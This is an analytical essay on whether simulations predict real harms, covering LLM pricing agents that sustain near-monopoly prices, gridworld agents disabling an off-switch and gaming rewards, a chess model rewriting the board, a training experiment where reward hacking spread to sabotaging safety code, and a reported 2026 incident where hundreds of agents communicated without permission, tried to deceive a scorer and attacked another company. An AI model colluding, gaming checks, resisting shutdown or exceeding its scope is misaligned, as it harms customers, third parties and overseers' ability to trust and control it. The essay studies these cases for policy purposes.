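The main reason to doubt that the pricing simulations apply to real firms has been that Q-learning agents learn slowly. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sara Fish and her co-authors tested whether language models, which need no such training, would also keep prices high. They placed copies of GPT-4 in the two-seller market from the Q-learning experiment and told them to maximise long-run profit. Prices rose above the competitive level within 300 periods, by an amount that depended on how the instructions were worded.

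In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) extended the experiment to four sellers and four models, the cheapest versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek. Each model received the last 20 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits, and could write two short notes for its next round. It did not get the demand formula and could not communicate with the other sellers. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Lee ran 11 combinations of models 20 times each, with 200 rounds per run. The table shows eight of them, with profit gain again measured from 0% for competition to 100% for monopoly.

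| Four sellers | Average price | Profit gain | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| All Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| All DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| All GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 16 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 5 |

Most runs that settled did so within about 30 rounds, which is a month if sellers set one price a day. The objection about time is therefore weak for these sellers. But the profit gain alone would be a poor guide for an authority, because prices in the GPT markets drifted so far above the monopoly level that the firms lost customers and earned less than under competition, while the remaining customers paid more than a cartel would have charged.

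Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Gemini always opened at 3.00, the highest average opening price, and markets with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at high prices. The market with one seller from each of the four models ended close to the competitive price on average. Lee cautions that after correction for the number of comparisons, no effect of mixing remained significant under the main test, although the four-model result remained significant under another test.

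Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, are more optimistic that variety among agents reduces collusion. They used DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model. Two copies told to value long-run profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. This markup fell to 10% when one copy had a short horizon, and to 7% when one could see less of its rival's past prices. Against a Q-learning program, the markup was 2% if the program had stopped learning and 8% if it was still learning. But a large and a small version of the model still charged 21% more than the competitive price, with the small one following the large one's lead.

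The number of sellers also mattered. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, three copies raised prices by 36%, four by 11% and five by only 3%. Lee's four DeepSeek sellers charged about 13% more than the competitive price, close to Keppo and colleagues' figure for four, but his four Claude sellers charged about 44% more. An authority that relied on Keppo and colleagues' results to decide that four or five competitors are enough could therefore be wrong if sellers used a different model.

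### The model and the way a firm uses it

Lee's sellers often wrote about stability and cooperation, but such statements can be misleading evidence that they had worked out a collusive strategy. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers never moved from their opening price of 3.00, which they described as a stable cooperative equilibrium. By Lee's demand formula, each earned about 0.03 per round. One seller could have earned about 0.46 by cutting its price to 2.05. Even if the other three had immediately matched the cut, each would have earned 0.20, still far more than at 3.00.

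Retaliation was also weak overall. After round 30, Gemini lowered its price in only 22% of cases where a rival had newly undercut it, and Claude in 18%. When two Gemini sellers competed with two DeepSeek sellers, DeepSeek charged about six cents less on average and earned more of the profit. Lee points out that a law holding the price leader responsible would penalise the seller that gained less from the high prices.

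The way a firm sets up the model can matter as much as the choice of model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested two arrangements in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. In one, the model saw the full history of prices, including its rival's, and set a new price every round. Two such sellers kept prices high. In the other, the model received a summary of past results and, every 25 rounds, chose a set of probabilities from which a program drew the prices. Two of those sellers moved towards competition. The arrangements differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't identify which difference matters most. But it supports the researchers' advice that auditors examine how a firm has deployed a model, as well as the model and its instructions.

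These experiments renew the concern about prices, but they don't confirm that Q-learning programs collude in real markets. Unlike those programs, a language model draws on its training texts, which probably include textbooks on price competition. The simulated sellers are closer to real ones, since a firm can buy the same model that the researchers tested. But a formula still stands in for the customers, and the firm's instructions, data and human oversight may differ from those in the experiment. Lee expects the ranking of the models to go out of date as companies replace them. An authority that relied on such tests would have to repeat them for new models and for the arrangements that firms actually use.

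### Outcome, response and mechanism

High prices in both a simulation and a real market are the weakest form of agreement between the two, because high prices have so many possible causes. They can still justify an inquiry, and for that purpose the margins at German stations strengthen the warning from the pricing simulations, even if the stations' software was nothing like Q-learning. Keppo and colleagues likewise judge language models by the prices they set, because nobody can yet find the cause by examining the model's internals.

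Simulated agents are more useful when they respond to a change as real people or firms do, because a policy is itself a change. In both the petrol data and Werner's two-seller markets, prices rose when both sellers used software but not when only one did. This supports watching markets where every competitor has adopted software. It gives much less support to a rule about mergers, because mergers change the number of sellers, and agreement about one change doesn't confirm agreement about another. When the number of sellers changed, Werner's people and programs agreed only on the direction of the effect, and Keppo and colleagues' language models charged more with three sellers than with two.

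Agreement between simulations and real markets is hardest to establish for the mechanism, but the choice of remedy depends on the mechanism for petrol stations, as it did for the simulated sellers. Requiring competing stations to use different software vendors might lower prices if German margins rose because those stations bought from one vendor, but it might do nothing if independent programs had each learned to match price cuts. Clark and Ershov therefore recommend a census of the software that petrol stations use. A census would show whether margins rose only where competitors shared a vendor, which further simulation cannot show.

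## Did toy experiments foretell how deployed AI agents misbehave?

Researchers also use simple RL agents as stand-ins for larger AI systems. The argument is that if a small program learns to cheat a badly written scoring rule, a large one may do the same, so governments should regulate its developers before it does serious harm. Both are learning programs, but they may differ vastly in size and be trained in different ways. For years there was little evidence from large systems to compare with the toy results, but now there is some.

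### A camera, a button and a coin

In September 2015, Stuart Armstrong proposed a small puzzle about a robot that escapes supervision. *DQN agent in toy control problem* describes an agent trained on a version of it. The robot moves around a 5-by-7 grid and can push six blocks but not pull them. It is supposed to push exactly one block into a hole in the corner. A camera monitors the bottom row and ends the run when it detects a block going in. Each block in the hole earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, so a run that goes as intended earns 0.8 on average. But if the robot first leaves a block in the bottom row, that block obstructs the camera, and the robot can push in several others, earning an average of 2.4 for three.

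The agent seemed to learn to push a block into the hole within 3,000 actions, and to put a block in the bottom row first by 30,000. According to the write-up, it is hard to tell what the network had learned. Caution is also warranted because one block starts only three pushes from the hole. An agent that also counted the rewards it would earn after a restart would do better to push that block in repeatedly than to spend time obstructing the camera. The experiment is clearer evidence that the scoring allowed cheating than that the agent cheated on purpose.

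*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents eight such problems on grids of at most 10 by 10 squares. The agent receives a visible reward, while a hidden *performance function* measures what the designers want. The two differ in four of the problems. In one, a boat earns 3 points whenever it enters a marked square in the right direction, and it can collect as many points by going back and forth over one square as by sailing round the course. In another, the agent is rewarded for the number of tomato plants that look watered, and it can put a bucket over its head to make them all look watered.

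The off-switch problem shows that a simple reward can give an agent a reason to resist interruption. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. On the direct route, there is a 50% chance that an interruption will freeze it until the run ends at 100 steps. The agent can take a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses five of the gridworlds, gives the lengths of the direct route and the detour as 8 and 12 steps. The direct route therefore brings 42 half the time and −100 the other half, an average of −29, while the detour always brings 38. An agent that maximises its average reward will press the button, although it is not directly rewarded for staying switched on.

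Sometimes the extra reward for misbehaving is much smaller. In a problem about side effects, the agent's shortest route involves pushing a box into a corner, where the agent can't retrieve it. That route earns 45 points and the careful one 43, but the short route's hidden score is only 35.

DeepMind (2017), which developed the gridworlds, reported that of two standard algorithms, A2C learned to press the button, while Rainbow went straight to the goal. Both took irreversible actions in the box problem. The same reward and button led to resistance in A2C but not in Rainbow, which is a reason not to treat "RL agents" as a single kind of thing.

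DeepMind called these results unsurprising, because nobody had designed the algorithms to solve such problems. Leike and colleagues had also deliberately put loopholes in the gridworlds, whereas nobody had built collusion into the pricing experiment. The gridworlds are good evidence that ordinary algorithms will use a loophole that raises their score, but not of how often real scoring systems contain one. Leike and colleagues also discarded the worst-performing quarter of their 20 runs, so the results describe agents that learned well.

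"AI Safety Gridworlds" proposed its environments only as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely in a simple world is unlikely to behave safely in a complicated one. Passing them would be much weaker evidence about how an algorithm behaves in a complicated world.

In the last of the three experiments, the score correctly rewarded the intended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through a level, avoids enemies and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the enemies and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses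 them to pursue a goal other than the intended one.

They found the same pattern in other games. In one, the agent earned points by opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worth nothing.

A later experiment shows why the comparison with chance matters. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59% of the test levels, while a program that picked at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.5%. Most of the coins the trained agent got may have been in its path already.

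The problem was also easy to reduce. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the agent by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to reduce it. This is encouraging if developers know which two things their training has confused. The CoinRun researchers knew because they had set up the confusion themselves.

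Langosco and colleagues also draw a much larger conclusion, that a highly advanced system with the wrong goal might resist shutdown and that humans could lose control. Their experiments support the premise that a correct reward doesn't guarantee the intended goal. The rest depends on theoretical arguments about what such a system would do, which a platform game can't test.

### The prediction and the first evidence from large systems

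The block world and the gridworlds support the prediction that agents trained on a score will exploit gaps between the score and its purpose. CoinRun shows that an agent may go wrong even without such a gap, if something else was correlated with the score throughout training. As with collusion between pricing programs, showing that these failures can happen doesn't show that they occur in commercial AI systems.

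*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, discusses an experiment in which language models played chess against a powerful chess program. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 8%. Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 often cheated, though they are sceptical of stronger claims. They object that the experimenters also counted unexpected moves as possible cheating, when the model might just have played badly.

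Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported a closer test in 2025. Its researchers selected coding tasks from their real training process whose automatic checks a model could pass by cheating. They first gave a language model information about such cheats, then trained it on the tasks. It learned to cheat, as one would expect from the gridworlds. It also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded, including attempts to sabotage code for safety research. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

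In that last comparison, the cheating stayed the same while its apparent meaning changed, which suggests that what a language model learns from a reward depends partly on how the situation is described. The gridworld experiments couldn't have shown this, because their agents don't process language. The experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training goes wrong, since the researchers picked vulnerable tasks and supplied the hints.

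### The incident of July 2026

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' messages and records over six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of the investigators work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

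About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. They looked for a general way to get a passing score anyway, which led to the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked rather than to steal answers.

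The agents expected the scorer to check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way, and they worked hard on ways to deceive it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not implemented that check.

This closely resembles the toy prediction. A passing score was supposed to show that an agent could exploit a particular flaw, and the agents tried to get the score without exploiting it. The incident also resembles the block world, where blocking the camera helped the robot only because the camera kept it from getting more reward. But the agents were taking a test, not working for customers, so the incident is evidence about what such systems can do with access to real computers, and only indirect evidence about their behavior in everyday use. The same is true of Anthropic's experiment, which took place in training.

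### How often, how badly and when

The early experiments correctly predicted the kind of failure but gave no usable estimate of its frequency, which is hard to estimate even from the July figures. Of 533 agents that had been communicating for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon joined it. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if the total was 20,000, only 3.5% took part. The 90% figure covers agents that had already found one another and were reading the same messages, so their decisions were far from independent. The 3.5% figure includes agents that may never have had the opportunity to join. A regulator couldn't use either figure to tell how often agents on ordinary tasks will attack someone.

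The designers of a gridworld choose how severe each failure is. Leike and colleagues, for example, set the penalty for a box in a corner at 10 points. In CoinRun, the worst an agent can do is miss a coin. An agent that can only move around a grid can't break into a company, however strongly it pursues its score. The same kind of failure can therefore be trivial in one setting and serious in another, depending on what the agent can reach.

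The toy experiments also did not predict that agents would cooperate. Each had a single agent, and Leike and colleagues had left out problems with several agents because these were harder to build as gridworlds. In July, some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to obtain information for the others. An agent that maximised only its own score would not normally do that. Some of them thought they could no longer pass and so had little to lose, but Wijk and colleagues also found a general inclination to help other agents, so score exploitation does not fully describe what happened.

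Leike and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the problems they described might not matter much until someone built powerful general systems, but they didn't predict when that would happen. One of the July investigators later published a personal post on Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If someone who studies these risks professionally was surprised in 2026, the experiments of 2015 to 2022 can't have given much indication of when such incidents would occur. She calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one.

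### Lessons from research on apes

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. When a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, the researchers thought they were close to a breakthrough. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim. He found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it, and that Nim had mostly learned to keep signing until he got food or tickles.

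Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in the AI research, including a reliance on anecdote. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through a website and lied to him to get past a CAPTCHA. They point out that a researcher had suggested the website and did the browsing for the model. Nobody has published the full instructions, so the model may have had other hints.

Another problem is **missing controls**. In one experiment, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and it did. They presented this as a reason for governments to worry that models will hide their abilities. A simpler explanation is that the model was following instructions. In other experiments, a model receives two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a set of problems and to shut itself down, and sometimes follows the first. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating this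 with a harmless story. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver in the same way without anyone considering it a threat to humanity.

They also complain that the field has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and that it describes models in human terms. One paper describes a model as "pretending" over a hundred times, although it is unclear what pretending means for a system that can play many characters. Playing a character convincingly doesn't show that the system has that character's goals.

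This is a strong critique of claims about hidden intentions, but it barely weakens the prediction from toy experiments. Summerfield and colleagues cite a large literature in which badly specified rewards cause RL agents to misbehave, and they accept that language models have the same problem. A secret plan isn't needed to explain why the boat in the gridworld goes back and forth over one square. Someone who wants to regulate how developers test their scoring systems can rely on the evidence for reward hacking without first proving that any model schemes.

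One could argue that anecdotes are enough when the aim is to find the worst a system can do. Summerfield and colleagues respond with the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out. One bad call could be cheating or a mistake, and only a pattern of bad calls would show which. Their response is persuasive for claims about a model's tendencies, but less so for claims about its abilities, because an agent that breaks into a company once has shown that it can, whatever the cause.

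### Which of these criticisms the later evidence answers

The July investigation provides much more than anecdotal evidence. Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents. They found successful tampering in about 7% of those records, mostly small trials. They also counted agents that had shown an interest in tampering, and this count again depended on the definition. It was at least 20% under a strict definition and about 50% under earlier, looser ones. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the sorting to AI programs, which they describe as often unreliable. The investigation also covered only one incident at one company, and whether that incident was part of a wider pattern was outside its remit.

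OpenAI had asked the agents to exploit software, so some of what they did was simply the task. But they also attacked another company, which nobody had asked them to do and which they wrote was out of scope. The complaint that models misbehave only when told to is therefore much weaker now. An investigation after the fact has no control group, so it can't show whether the impossible tasks caused the behaviour or merely made it more likely. Anthropic's experiment is better in this respect because the researchers changed the explanation given to the model and compared the results.

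The criticism of describing agents in human terms still applies. Wijk and colleagues write of agents' excitement and motives, and rely heavily on the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. Summerfield and colleagues warn that such text may reflect only part of the process that produces a model's actions. In this case, the agents' actions were consistent with what they wrote. Before the attack, most of the agents' shared activity went into finding ways to fool the evaluation. A regulator can report that activity as fact without deciding whether the agents wanted anything.

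### From classical RL to language models

Another objection is that some proposals for regulating AI are based on unsound arguments, and that their supporters apply claims about classical RL to language models without checking that the claims hold there.

According to one disputed argument, training will probably produce a schemer, a system that behaves well during training in order to pursue a hidden goal later. This is supposedly likely because many different goals would lead a system to scheme, whereas only a few are the ones its developers intended. Critics reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn to add. For any set of practice sums, far more functions get those sums right and all others wrong than get every sum right. Yet networks often do learn to add, because training doesn't pick at random from everything that fits the data.

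Defenders of the counting argument say they meant to count the settings of a network's internal numbers, not the functions it could compute. Many different settings can produce the same behaviour. Counting settings would make a better argument, but nobody knows how to do it for a large network. The critics have shown that the argument is weak evidence for scheming, but this doesn't show that scheming is unlikely.

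The other part of the objection is about what a reward does. Many people assume that an RL agent *wants* reward, as a person might want money. In a basic version of the methods used to train language models, however, the reward appears only in the rule for changing the network:

change in the network = α · r · ∇ log p(a | s)

Here p(a | s) is the probability that the network chooses action a in situation s, and ∇ log p(a | s) is the direction of change that makes this choice more likely. The learning rate is α and the reward is r. A reward of 10 produces an update ten times as large as a reward of 1 would. The formula doesn't require the trained network to represent reward or to pursue it.

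On this view, the boat goes back and forth because training directly strengthened those moves. A language model that studied its scorer and worked out how to deceive it would be misbehaving for a different reason, even if people call both "reward hacking", so the boat would be poor evidence about the language model.

The distinction is correct and limits what anyone can infer from the gridworlds, but it has exceptions. Some RL systems search through possible future moves and choose those that lead to the most reward, which is much closer to pursuing reward. Some people who make this objection also accept that it is weaker for systems trained at length to pursue results on their own, and developers increasingly build agents this way.

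The July incident is the kind of evidence that was missing. The agents discussed the scorer, formed beliefs about it and acted on them, so it is no longer safe to assume that language models just repeat whatever training has strengthened. This doesn't prove that they value the score for its own sake. They may have treated a passing score as the task they had been given, much as a student might cheat in an exam without caring about the mark itself. The incident also doesn't strengthen the counting argument, because that argument concerns goals that a system hides over long periods, and these agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer during a test.

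It is still unknown how the behaviour arose. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate its origins in training, although OpenAI has said that its agents had been communicating without permission during training since May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. If some runs did, the failure is closer to the boat's, and developers could fix much of the problem by correcting the scores used in those runs. If the agents instead extended a general habit to a new situation, as the CoinRun agent did, correcting one score would leave the habit in place. A rule requiring developers to check their scoring systems would then miss much of the problem, and developers would also need to train and test their agents in far more varied situations.

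## How much evidence should a decision wait for?

Nobody has yet established how OpenAI's agents came to behave as they did in July 2026, and economists still disagree about why simulated sellers keep their prices high. Governments have to decide what to do in the meantime, even if they decide to change nothing. How much evidence they need depends on the burden a measure would impose and the harm it could prevent, so two officials can agree on what a toy experiment shows and still disagree about whether to act on it.

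### A ban, a monitoring scheme and a toy result

An invented example shows how this works. Suppose an authority believes there is a 5% chance that pricing programs in some industry will learn to collude. Researchers then publish a toy experiment in which similar programs do so. The authority reckons that the researchers had a 90% chance of getting this result if the risk is real, and a 60% chance if it isn't, because a toy market can produce high prices for reasons that don't apply to real ones. The result is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the risk is real. Statisticians call this number the *likelihood ratio*, and use it to update the odds:

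new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 1.5 to 19, or a probability of about 7%. Suppose that, instead of the toy experiment, the authority had an audit of programs that firms actually use. If the audit found collusion, and that finding was nine times as likely if the risk is real as if it isn't, the odds would be 9 to 19, or a probability of about 32%.

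If the programs collude, customers will lose 10 units. A ban on learning programs costs 1 unit and prevents that loss, so on average it is worth its cost if the probability of collusion is above 10%. Monitoring costs 0.5 units and prevents the same loss, so it is worth its cost if the probability is above 5%. The toy result is therefore enough to justify monitoring but not a ban.

If monitoring worked as well as a ban at half the cost, it would always be the better choice, even after the audit. A ban is worth considering only if monitoring would miss some of the harm, so the table assumes that monitoring prevents 80% of the loss.

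| Evidence | Probability of collusion | Average net gain from monitoring | Average net gain from a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Toy result | 7% | 0.09 | −0.27 |
| Audit | 32% | 2.07 | 2.21 |

With these figures, the authority should do nothing below about 6%, monitor between 6% and 25%, and ban the programs above 25%.

An official who thought customers would lose 40 units instead of 10 should prefer the ban based on the toy result alone. This official and a more cautious colleague might argue at length about whether the toy market was realistic enough, even though both accept the figure of 7%. They actually disagree about how much customers would lose, and more simulations of the programs' behaviour would not settle that.

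Other disputes are about the evidence. A sceptic might think the toy result only 1.1 times as likely if the risk is real as if it is not. That gives a probability of about 5.5%, too low to justify monitoring. Better experiments could help resolve this kind of dispute, but repeating the old one would not. A second toy result with a ratio of 1.5 would raise the probability from 7% to almost 11% if it were independent of the first. But many of the pricing experiments use the same simulated market, so an authority that counted each as independent evidence would become far too confident.

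### When it pays to wait

The authority may also be able to wait until it knows more. Suppose other evidence has already raised the probability to 20% and a ban is the only measure available. Banning the programs now would bring an average net gain of 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1. The authority could instead wait a year for an audit that detects 90% of real risks and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other cases.

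This audit has a 74% chance of finding nothing, which would spare the authority the cost of a ban and save 0.74 on average. There is also a 2% chance that the risk is real and the audit misses it, which costs 0.2 on average. If a share *s* of customers' total loss occurs during the year before the audit is finished, the delay costs another 0.18 × 10 × *s*, or 1.8*s*. Waiting is better if 1.8*s* is less than 0.74 − 0.2 = 0.54, so less than 30% of the loss must occur in that year. It can therefore be better to postpone a ban even when the ban is worth its cost on average.

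This calculation assumes that the authority can't recover the cost of a ban, for example because firms have scrapped their software. Suppose it could instead suspend the programs for the year at a cost of 0.1 and then decide. The suspension would prevent an average loss of 0.2 × 10 × *s*, or 2*s*, so it would be worth its cost if more than 5% of the total loss would otherwise occur in that year. A measure that is easy to undo therefore needs a much weaker case for urgency.

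It also matters whether the harm can be undone. Courts can make a cartel repay some of what customers lost, so a year of high prices is a smaller reason to hurry than a year of overfishing that might destroy a fish stock. Waiting is useful only if somebody is carrying out the audit.

### Rules that produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that much of the evidence governments might wait for will never appear unless they require it. The paper responds to politicians, investors and researchers who wanted AI regulation to meet a high standard of evidence, including California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed an AI safety bill and called for rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable, but they object to using weak evidence as a reason to postpone transparency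 rules, since those rules would help produce the missing evidence.

Casper and colleagues also argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Some harms are also much harder to measure in a laboratory than others, so researchers know less about them. And much of the research comes from companies that regulation would affect, or from academics they have funded. Casper and colleagues compare this with the debate over smoking, in which a cancer doctor told the US Congress in 1965 that it should take no action without "reasonably positive evidence".

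A good safety record can also mislead, as decades of fishing without a collapse could mislead the fishery ministry. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes had helped persuade engineers to neglect warnings.

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. They list 15 goals, including registering advanced systems, assessing risks independently, protecting whistleblowers and reporting serious incidents. When they compared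 six countries and the EU in February 2025, only the EU had enacted a duty to report incidents.

Their distinction fits the invented example well, since the toy result justified monitoring but not a ban. They are less convincing about costs, calling the downside of registering large systems "practically negligible", which is plausible for one form but less so for 15 duties together. In the table, monitoring loses money when the only basis for it is the original 5%. A lack of evidence therefore isn't enough to justify every process rule, because most imaginary risks have little evidence behind them too.

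Casper and colleagues partly answer this, because their proposed rules aren't tied to any particular risk. A monitoring scheme that covered two separate risks, each with a 5% probability and a loss of 10, would prevent an average loss of 0.8 for a cost of 0.5. So the case is stronger for general reporting duties than for a separate scheme for each toy result.

### How much scientists have to agree

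The articles that Casper and colleagues criticise include *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors published in 2024. They quote it as arguing that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. The article sets four goals for researchers and policymakers: a classification of the risks, research on how much AI adds to each, a classification of possible measures, and a plan that matches measures to circumstances. Casper and colleagues think these goals are too vague for anyone to know when they have been met. They also complain that the article didn't disclose five authors' ties to companies. The article later gained a note saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations.

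The two groups disagree less about toy results than this exchange suggests. Both would ask for more evidence before a ban than before a reporting duty, because a ban usually commits regulators to much more. The 2024 article also supports a registry and incident reporting, but Casper and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify how regulators should bring these about, and they want governments to impose such duties by law now. The difference matters in practice because a company that has just had an embarrassing failure is unlikely to volunteer the details.

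Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, focuses more on how researchers reach agreement. He defines rigorous evidence as information from transparent, replicable and sound methods, including simulations, and scientific consensus as general agreement among experts based on such evidence as it accumulates. By these definitions, the pricing experiment is probably rigorous evidence, since other researchers have reproduced its high prices, but there is no consensus on what it means for real markets. The definition of rigorous evidence doesn't cover whether a result holds outside the simulation, so an official would have to ask about that separately.

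Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, organise the search for consensus, using the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a model. The IPCC has produced six major assessments in 37 years. That pace would be too slow for assessing pricing software, which firms may replace every few months. Bommasani acknowledges that evidence and consensus often emerge slowly, and concludes that researchers should pursue both more aggressively.

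One part of the IPCC's procedure could help sooner. When its authors can't agree, they describe their uncertainty in standard terms tied to a scale of probabilities and can record dissent. The authority in the example needs a reasonable probability for its calculation, and it could use a range of expert estimates long before the experts agreed on a single figure.

### The British response to the pricing research

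Competition authorities were looking into algorithmic collusion before the best-known experiment appeared in a journal in 2020. Calvano and colleagues mention a hearing at the US Federal Trade Commission in November 2018, papers from the Canadian and British authorities, and a 2019 report for the European Commission. This was a sensible use of early research, because hearings and reports cost little and don't commit anyone to a ban.

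Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) set out its current position in March 2026. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) describes four ways in which software might help firms collude:

- Firms agree to fix prices and use software to carry out the agreement. In a 2016 case, two online poster sellers did this on Amazon.
- Competitors exchange confidential information through a shared program, which may also recommend their prices.
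- Each firm uses a program that reacts predictably to the others, for example by matching every price cut.
- Advanced AI systems learn to coordinate although nobody intended it.

The Q-learning experiment is evidence mainly for the last of these. The CMA cites it among the studies that have "supported concern", along with the German petrol data and later work on language models, but says there is "no overall consensus". The CMA doesn't cite den Boer and colleagues' critique, although a version had been public since at least 2022.

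The CMA responded with something close to the monitoring in the example and has not proposed banning learning programs. It screens markets for signs of algorithmic collusion and offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels. Firms that report their own cartel can get lighter treatment, and the CMA has extended this leniency policy to firms that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm. It also advises firms to find out what data their pricing software uses, test how language models respond to differently worded instructions, and consider explicitly instructing the models not to collude.

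The usual prohibition on collusion in British law requires an agreement or a "concerted practice" between firms, which may be impossible to show if each firm's program learned separately. But after a market investigation, the CMA may be able to remedy coordination without establishing whether the firms had reached an understanding. This makes it less urgent to decide whether simulated sellers "really" collude, since the CMA could act once it had evidence of the effects in a particular market.

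### American courts and shared software

The main US antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, requires proof of an agreement. The cases of 2026 therefore depend almost entirely on what competitors shared with one another rather than on what their programs learned.

The most informative ruling is *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), from the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey. Guests of casino hotels in Atlantic City allege that the hotels continuously sent confidential prices and occupancy figures to a program called Rainmaker, which used the combined data to recommend a room price to each hotel. The guests say that the hotels accepted about 90% of the recommendations, and that in 2022 the hotels rented out 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25% more for them. That would be odd for competing casino hotels, which have a strong reason to fill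 their rooms because guests also gamble.

A lower court had dismissed the case in 2024, partly because the guests hadn't shown how the program used the hotels' data. The Third Circuit reversed in July 2026, holding that the guests couldn't be expected to explain proprietary software before they had a chance to obtain documents about it. Casper and colleagues make much the same argument about AI regulation, that it is unreasonable to demand evidence before a disputed step when only that step can produce it. The judges took the allegations as true for the appeal and made no finding about how Rainmaker works. The opinion doesn't cite the Q-learning experiment, but it does cite other economic research on pricing algorithms, including a finding that better forecasts of demand can tempt firms to undercut each other.

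In 2025, another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had upheld the dismissal of a claim about Las Vegas hotels that used the same software. Mondaq's *Leaving Las Vegas* attributes the different outcomes to the facts alleged, not to a disagreement about the law. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus among courts that such claims can go forward if plaintiffs allege that competitors pooled confidential data for the algorithm to use, and otherwise fail.

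Under that approach, US courts would probably dismiss a claim against the sellers in the pricing experiment, because their programs learned separately and saw only each other's public prices. Even if real firms used such programs and customers paid nearly monopoly prices, there might be no agreement for a court to penalize. Better evidence of learned punishment would not change that, so anyone who wants US law to cover independent learning would need to change the law or persuade courts to read it differently.

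In the largest rental case, renters sued the software company RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators, alleging that RealPage's shared software helped landlords collude to raise rents. A federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlements compensate renters but don't establish how the software affected rents, so they add little to the scientific evidence.

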